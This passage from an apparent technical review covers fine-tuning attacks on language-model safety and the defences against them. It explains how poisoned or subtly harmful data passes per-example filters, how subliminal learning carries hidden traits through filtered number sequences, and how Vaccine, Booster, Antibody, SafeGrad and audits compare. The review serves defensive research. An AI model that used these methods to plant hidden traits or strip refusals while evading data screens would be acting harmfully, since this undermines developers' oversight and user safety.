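| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

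The gradient of the safety loss is $(b, a)$. This is $(0, 0)$ at the starting weights, so a gradient score computed there is 0 for both examples. GradShield's ideal score would flag both, because leaving out either one brings the loss back to 0. But its practical score would miss them because it uses the starting weights.

In real data, the damage from individual examples doesn't seem to simply add up either. Hsiung and colleagues found that 100 similar list questions did more damage than all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and in Wang and colleagues' main example, safety fell slowly at first and then quickly. Safety Optimal Transport weights examples jointly, but by how well they match its reference sets, not by the damage they do together.

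Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that defences that judge training samples one at a time are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent fine-tuning attacks. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. A provider that filters its data therefore still has to test the trained model.

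### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt such as "You love owls" and then continues short sequences of numbers.
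2. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the system prompt.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and other researchers later found it in Gemma-3-4B.

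There is a theoretical reason to expect this when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Let $\theta_0$ be those weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the weights of a teacher that has since been through a little training of its own. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the rate at which the model's outputs on the training prompts change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student learns to match them under a squared-error loss with learning rate $\eta$, its first step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

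$$\left\langle \eta J^\top J\Delta,\ \Delta \right\rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. $\Delta$ includes everything that changed in the teacher, including its love of owls. A student with different starting weights would have a different $J$, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

A system prompt doesn't change a teacher's weights, so we need another explanation for how prompted teachers pass on traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the teacher's hidden states, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Across ten traits, adding a model's own vector made that model better at predicting text it had written under the prompt. The effect was weaker on text from other models, which suggests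 that much of the signal is model-specific.

This creates a risk for any filter that scores data with other models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Gemma on text that another copy of Gemma wrote under a biased prompt. The hidden signal might hardly affect the scores from Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and consensus scoring cannot recover a signal missing from all three. Scoring with Gemma might also not help, because a reference set of refusals and harmful answers would not reveal an unrelated trait. Wu and colleagues' main experiments do not test this risk, because neither Alpaca nor Dolly came from a copy of a target model.

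### How far the shared-base condition holds

A shared base model makes subliminal learning much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models on number sequences from biased teachers. They varied whether the teacher and student shared the same starting weights for pretraining, order of pretraining data, and size or architecture. They also trained control students on numbers from unbiased models.

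The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did. It also shows the median increase in that probability among those students. Pythia and OLMo are families of small open models.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
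| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was usually weak but real. Between Pythia and OLMo, more than about 4% of students scored above every control, which would rarely happen by chance. Transfer was strong in a few cases, including one Pythia student with different starting weights and a different data order that gained 61.1 points.

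Learned skills seem harder to pass between different models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters passed some of the skill to students through its answers on other tasks. In one setup, a student with the same base model as the teacher reached 59.8% accuracy on letter counting, 32.5 points above the base model. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

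Ordinary text may carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a biased teacher model answered Alpaca instructions and a filter removed every answer that mentioned the subject of the bias. The bias still reached student models from other families. Later work attributes this to faint traces of meaning in the answers, which people and language models can often recognise. Reading the data carefully may therefore catch some transfer between families, but it would not help with lists of numbers.

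To find where the signal was, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia therefore came from how often each number appeared across the whole dataset, and a filter that scores one sequence at a time would find little of it.

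Gentler training settings can also make hidden traits easier to pass on. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 87% of the time after training with a rank-1 LoRA correction, the smallest possible. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values also strengthened the transfer. LoRA and small weight changes usually help preserve refusals, so a developer who chooses them for that reason may also make this transfer more likely.

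*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concluded that the effect depends on LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagree because full fine-tuning on 500,000 sequences also produced strong transfer in their experiments.

Most of this research concerns simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so it is unclear how easily a weaker tendency to refuse would pass between models. A developer can reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each part of a dataset and avoiding text from altered or specially prompted copies of the target model.

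### Strengthening the model beforehand

Because filtering alone cannot fully prevent the loss of safety, Li and colleagues suggest combining LARF with safety-aware fine-tuning, but they did not test the combination.

A provider can also prepare the model before any customer data arrives. Akram and colleagues combined two such methods, Vaccine and Booster. During refusal training, Vaccine shifts the outputs of the model's attention modules in the direction that makes refusals least likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Booster simulates an attack on the weights. It computes the gradient $g_h$ of the loss on harmful answers, takes a small step that makes those answers more likely, and computes the gradient again as $\tilde g_h$. The combined method updates the weights with

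$$g = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde g_h)$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient for refusals under Vaccine's shift, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of Booster's term. That term reduces the progress a harmful step can make. If one simulated step lowers the loss on harmful answers from 3.0 to 2.2, for example, training moves the weights towards values where the same step lowers it by less than 0.8.

The researchers prepared Llama-2-7B with each method and then fine-tuned it on 500 openly harmful examples. Before this attack, every version refused all the test requests. Afterwards, the model prepared with the combined method averaged 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower scores mean safer content, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. But it refused only 20% of the requests, compared with 50% for Booster and 30% for Vaccine.

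The test used only ten requests, so these differences are weak evidence. When the researchers repeated the combined method with the same settings, the model refused 40% of requests instead of 20%. They also had no undefended model for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much any of the methods helped.

A provider that prepares the model before fine-tuning never has to inspect the customer's data, and it does the extra computation only once. The combined method takes about four times as much computation per step as ordinary refusal training, but it adds none to later fine-tuning. However, the protection is fixed in advance, so a long or aggressive training run may gradually remove it.

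### Limiting harmful gradients during training

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, added a second line of defence that works while the model trains on the customer's data. Antibody first prepares the model in a similar way to Booster, so that small steps on harmful examples achieve little. During fine-tuning, it then compares the probability of each training answer $y$ with that of a standard refusal $y_r$ to the same prompt:

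$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y_r\mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much example $i$ contributes to the update, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 1$ and a batch of two examples that score 2 and −1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. A model that still refuses harmful requests gives a dangerous answer a low score, so it learns little from that answer. Antibody recalculates the weights for every batch, whereas a filter fixes its decisions before training.

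Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four kinds of task data mixed with harmful examples, which made up 20% of the mixture by default. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), as judged by a moderation model. Lisa, another defence, alternates between training on the customer's data and training on refusals.

| Task | No defence | Vaccine | Booster | Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
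| SST2 (film-review sentiment) | 36.3% | 44.2% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| AGNEWS (news topics) | 34.6% | 39.7% | 15.9% | 20.9% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.9% | 23.6% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 39.5% | 55.9% | 36.9% | 11.4% | 24.2% |

Antibody almost eliminated harmful answers on the three narrow tasks without lowering task accuracy. It was much less effective on general instructions, where Lisa did better. That result comes from a single run with only 700 examples and 100 passes through the data, but it is relevant because most filter experiments also use general instructions. On three of the four tasks, the model was less safe with Vaccine alone than with no defence.

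An ablation on the mathematics data comes closest to testing filtering combined with another defence, because Antibody's weights act like a soft filter on whole examples. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Defence | ASR | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Prepare the model to resist harmful steps | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Weight the examples during fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.8% |
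| Train it to keep refusing after a simulated attack | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Weighting the examples prevented about two-thirds of the harmful answers that remained after the first stage of preparation, which suggests that the two kinds of defence complement each other. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the weights on an unprepared model, so the ablation does not show how well they would work alone.

Antibody's weights are unlikely to help much with safety-degrading examples. A safety-aligned model assigns a much higher probability to a helpful answer about parenting than to a refusal, so Antibody would not treat the example as harmful. In this respect, its score is more like a content classifier's than LARF's.

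Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, changed the gradient instead of weighting individual examples. At every step, SafeGrad computes the gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ for the customer's data and the gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ for a small set of harmful requests. If their inner product is negative, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes safety:

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{user}},\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

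If a customer's gradient is $(-1, 2)$ and the safety gradient is $(2, -1)$, their inner product is −4 and the corrected gradient is $(0.6, 1.2)$. The corrected gradient has an inner product of 0 with the safety gradient, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, which trains the model to keep the original model's predictions on the harmful requests.

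SafeGrad can respond to some combinations that a filter would miss, because it checks for a conflict at every step. In the two-weight example, the safety gradient is $(0, 1)$ after training on A. Training on B would then raise the safety loss, so SafeGrad would block that step. SafeGrad would not detect a hidden behaviour that leaves the model's predictions on the safety requests unchanged, because that behaviour would cause no conflict.

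Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 film-review examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. SafeGrad reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 49.4% without a defence to 4.0%, while task accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. When 25% of the examples were harmful, the ASR was 4.2% with SafeGrad and 37.5% with a simpler method that mixes refusals into the customer's data.

Much of this protection may come from matching the original model's predictions. With only ten safety requests, the ASR was 4.6% when SafeGrad matched those predictions and 31.5% when it used an ordinary loss on refusals. The researchers did not test the matching without the gradient correction, so how much each contributes is unclear. Matching the predictions also takes a lot of computation. In one test, the full method used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

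It is unclear whether SafeGrad would help with ordinary data. Yi and colleagues found no conflict between the task and safety gradients when the data contained no harmful examples, with an average cosine of 0.02, compared with −0.16 for entirely harmful data. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that ordinary task gradients tend to oppose safety, so the answer may depend on the dataset. Even if the correction never applied, the safety gradient would still pull the model towards its original refusals. However, the SafeGrad experiments measured safety only after training on data with some harmful examples.

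The learning rate may matter too. The main experiments on Antibody and SafeGrad used $10^{-5}$, a fifth of the rate in Wu and colleagues' main tests. Antibody's ASR rose considerably when Nguyen and colleagues increased the rate to $10^{-4}$.

In Ref-Teacher, a method from 2025, a safety-aligned teacher model screens the customer's data while the new model learns from it. The teacher still has to recognise the harm in each example, so it probably misses some of the same harmful examples that other filters miss.

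None of the experiments on Antibody, SafeGrad or the combined Vaccine and Booster method used data that a separate filter had cleaned. A useful test would compare models trained on Alpaca or Dolly with LARF alone, SafeGrad alone and both together.

### Auditing the finished model

An audit after training can examine the combined effect of all the data, including interactions that no individual score measures. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, by Egler, Schulman and Carlini, describes an auditing agent that examines the dataset and the finished model together. This could reveal that the model's behaviour has changed even though the data looks harmless, unless the change is subtle.

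Researchers can also look for hidden traits in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the weight lens, a method that identifies a subliminal trait from a single trained model. It found the trait of nearly every student tested. Some of these traits did not appear in the pictures made by an image generator that used the student to process its prompts. An audit of behaviour alone could therefore miss a trait that is detectable in the weights. However, the traits were topics and preferences, such as animals, so these results do not show whether the method would detect weaker refusals.

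An audit of the fine-tuned model is most useful as a check on the filter, because the provider can then withhold an unsafe model even if every training example received a low risk score.

### When somebody fine-tunes open weights alone

All of these defences work only if whoever controls the training uses them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can choose the data, skip the filter and the audit, and use the ordinary loss. Filtering the original developer's data does not prevent that person from adding harmful examples later.

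Preparing the model beforehand is the only one of these defences that remains in the downloaded weights. Akram and colleagues mention TAR, a method designed to keep safeguards in place when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove them. But that person can keep training, raise the learning rate or use only harmful data. In Akram and colleagues' experiment, even the most resistant version stopped refusing half of the requests after one pass through 500 harmful examples.
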